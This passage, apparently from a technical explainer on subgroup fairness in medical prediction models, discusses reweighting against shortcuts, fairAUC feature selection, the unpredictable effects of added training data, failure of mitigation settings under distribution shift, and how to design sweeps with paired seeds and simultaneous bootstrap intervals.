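Grouping by sex did no better than grouping at random. Each sex already made up half of the training data, so resampling by sex changed nothing. Changing the weight of each sex also leaves pacemakers correlated with disease within each sex. Giving more weight to rare combinations, such as healthy people with pacemakers, removes that correlation. The accuracy gaps varied by 2 to 4.5 points between runs, so the rise in the worse group's accuracy is the more reliable result.

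The study reports only overall AUC. With resampling and worst-group training, overall AUC rose by more than 0.07 with the best groupings and fell by up to 0.08 with the worst. The results for AUC gaps could differ, since a shortcut doesn't always create a gap. The experiment also covers only shortcuts. If one group has weak features or wrong labels, reweighting can't supply the missing information.

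### Adding features or data

New features can close a gap without harming anyone. Return to the case in which group b's class means are 1 apart on the only useful test, and suppose the developers add independent tests that each separate the classes by 1 in both groups. If each group has its own weights, the AUCs change as follows:

| Tests added | AUC(a) | AUC(b) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.760 | 0.16 |
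| 1 | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.05 |

The gap shrinks because group a has less room to improve. Fong and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, fairAUC. In each round, it finds the group with the lower AUC and adds the feature that would raise that group's AUC the most. It stops when 1 minus the ratio of the lower AUC to the higher falls below a chosen tolerance. In the earlier simulation, the group with 30% of the people kept a lower AUC when developers chose features for overall AUC. With fairAUC, that group's AUC quickly caught up with the larger group's, and overall AUC was slightly lower. A third strategy, choosing whichever feature made the gap smallest, kept the gap low by picking uninformative features, so both groups had low AUCs.

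The procedure can still widen a gap if the new feature helps the other group even more. To prevent this, the researchers propose mixing noise into the feature for whichever group would end up ahead:

noisy feature = λ × feature + (1 − λ) × random noise

Neither group's AUC falls below its level in the previous round, but one group's AUC improves less than it could have. This is a mild form of levelling down, and a comparison with the previous model alone would not reveal it.

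The evidence from real data is less clear. On records of 6,172 defendants, fairAUC narrowed the AUC gap between people under 25 and older people in predicting violent reoffending, but the error bars were wide. The team also bought features from a data vendor, who could match only 1,679 of the defendants. Choosing among these features with fairAUC again gave a smaller gap than choosing for overall AUC. The vendor's data were from 2022, years after the outcomes, so this test shows that buying features is feasible but not that the features would have helped a court.

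Adding people to the training data has less predictable effects than adding features. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from each of 12 US hospitals, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one. At one hospital, every addition raised overall AUC and lowered the AUC for Black patients. Across the hospitals, the change in a group's AUC was not significantly related to how many of its members were added, how much its share of the data increased, or how similar the new patients were to the original ones.

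Some of this unpredictability is probably noise. Black patients made up 7% of that hospital's records, so a test sample of 400 would contain about 29 of them. Every addition at that hospital is compared with the same baseline, so if the baseline AUC for Black patients was high by chance, every addition would seem to harm them. With groups this small, the failure to find a pattern is also inconclusive. Still, the study doesn't support the common advice that more data from a group will improve predictions for that group. In the rotation example, adding members of group b helps only if the direction that suits them is close to the one that suits the patients the hospital will use the model on.

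Tan and colleagues also recalibrated their models with isotonic regression, which maps scores through a function that never decreases. As expected, this affected accuracy more than AUC.

### Why a setting tuned on the source can fail

Developers choose a mitigation parameter for a particular difference between groups, and that difference can change. Suppose the two groups' best directions are 60 degrees apart in the source, where developers finalize the model. In the target, group a's direction stays the same, but the angle between it and group b's direction is different. The table gives the gap for three models.

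| Angle in the target | Group a's rule for everyone | Shared rule with p = 0.5 | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 30° | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 60°, as in the source | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 120° | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The two mitigated models both have a gap of zero in the source, so which one will hold up better can't be judged from source data. The shared rule is safer if the groups become more alike, and separate rules are safer if they diverge. At 0 degrees, the model without mitigation is the best of the three, with an AUC of 0.921 in both groups. The shared rule with p = 0.5 also has no gap, but its AUC is only 0.890 in each group.

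Source data can even lead developers to focus on the wrong groups. In the chest X-ray experiment by Alloula and colleagues, the unmitigated model's accuracy on validation data with the same shortcut differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and 5.8 points between people with and without pacemakers. On test data without the shortcut, the sex gap was 5.2 points and the pacemaker gap was 22.0. A developer tuning on the validation data would have concentrated on the sex gap, which was the smaller one on the test data. Similarly, the skin model that Schrouff and colleagues took from the United States to Colombia had an accuracy gap of only 1 point between age groups at the source, so the source data would have given little warning of the age gap in Colombia.

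Sampling error can also cause failure, even without a shift. Suppose developers pick the p that makes the gap zero in a validation sample with 40 positives and 360 negatives from group b, and many more from group a. The gap has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. When the groups are 90 degrees apart, the gap changes quickly with p, so the chosen p has a standard error of only about 0.04. This rises to about 0.12 at 60 degrees and about 0.5 at 30 degrees, where the sample is almost useless for choosing p. The developers will still find a setting that looks successful because its observed gap is near zero.

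### Designing a sweep

A sweep trains and tests a model at many combinations of shift strength and mitigation parameter. It can show where a method helps, where it overshoots and how quickly it fails away from the conditions for which someone tuned it. A sound design has these steps:

1. Choose one kind of shift and a scale for it, such as an angle. Keep everything else the same, including the numbers of positives and negatives in each group, the features, the type of model and the training time. If prevalence or sample size changes along with the angle, the sweep can't show which one moved the gap.
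2. Decide whether the shift is between the groups in the training data, between source and target, or both. The two rotation tables in this section answer different questions. In the first, the developers fit the model at each angle. In the second, they fit it once and the target changes.
3. Include settings with no mitigation and settings strong enough to reverse the gap. Add separate models as a reference, and give every method the same amount of tuning.
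4. Repeat each combination with new training samples and random seeds. Use the same samples and seeds for every setting, so that comparisons between settings are paired.
5. Record the signed gap and each group's AUC. An absolute gap would hide the reversal above p = 0.5, and a gap alone would hide levelling down.
6. Put intervals on the whole surface, not just on single points.

Pairing runs by seed saves a lot of computing. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs, and the gaps for two settings have a correlation of 0.8 when they share a seed. With 20 seeds, the difference between the settings has a standard error of 0.004 if the runs are paired and 0.009 if they are not. Unpaired runs would need about 100 seeds for the same precision.

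A surface with five angles and seven weights has 35 points, so ordinary 95% intervals would miss the true value at nearly two of them on average. A bootstrap can produce intervals that cover the whole surface at once. Each resample draws seeds with replacement and keeps each seed's 35 results together. For each resample, the analyst finds the largest deviation from the original estimates, measured in standard errors, and then takes the 95th percentile of these maxima. Using that number in place of 1.96 gives a band that should contain the entire true surface about 95% of the time. The Bonferroni correction would use 3.19, which is simpler but usually gives a wider band. Resampling seeds captures the variation from training, but it captures the variation from testing only if each seed also draws new test cases. If the test set is fixed, the analyst also has to resample the people in it.

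The last decision, which setting to use, should not depend on the target's test labels. Liu and colleagues tried 11 values of λ on test data and drew the frontier of the best trade-offs. The frontier fairly represents what the method can do, but a hospital has to choose λ before it knows the outcomes, and its choice may not lie on the frontier. Tan and colleagues also used test results to identify the best source hospital for each group, so their finding has the same limitation.

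If some target outcomes are available, the developer can use one sample of people to choose the parameter and another for the final test. If only the features have shifted, the developer can use the weighted AUC described earlier instead of target labels. Otherwise, the developer can state a range of plausible shifts and pick the setting with the smallest worst-case gap among those that keep every group's AUC within the margin. If the angle in the target could be anywhere from 0 to 60 degrees, the worst gap is 0.03 for the shared rule with p = 0.5 and 0.16 for separate rules. If it could be anywhere from 30 to 90 degrees, the worst gap is 0.13 for the shared rule and 0.03 for separate rules. To choose between them, the developer has to judge which range is more believable from knowledge of the two populations.
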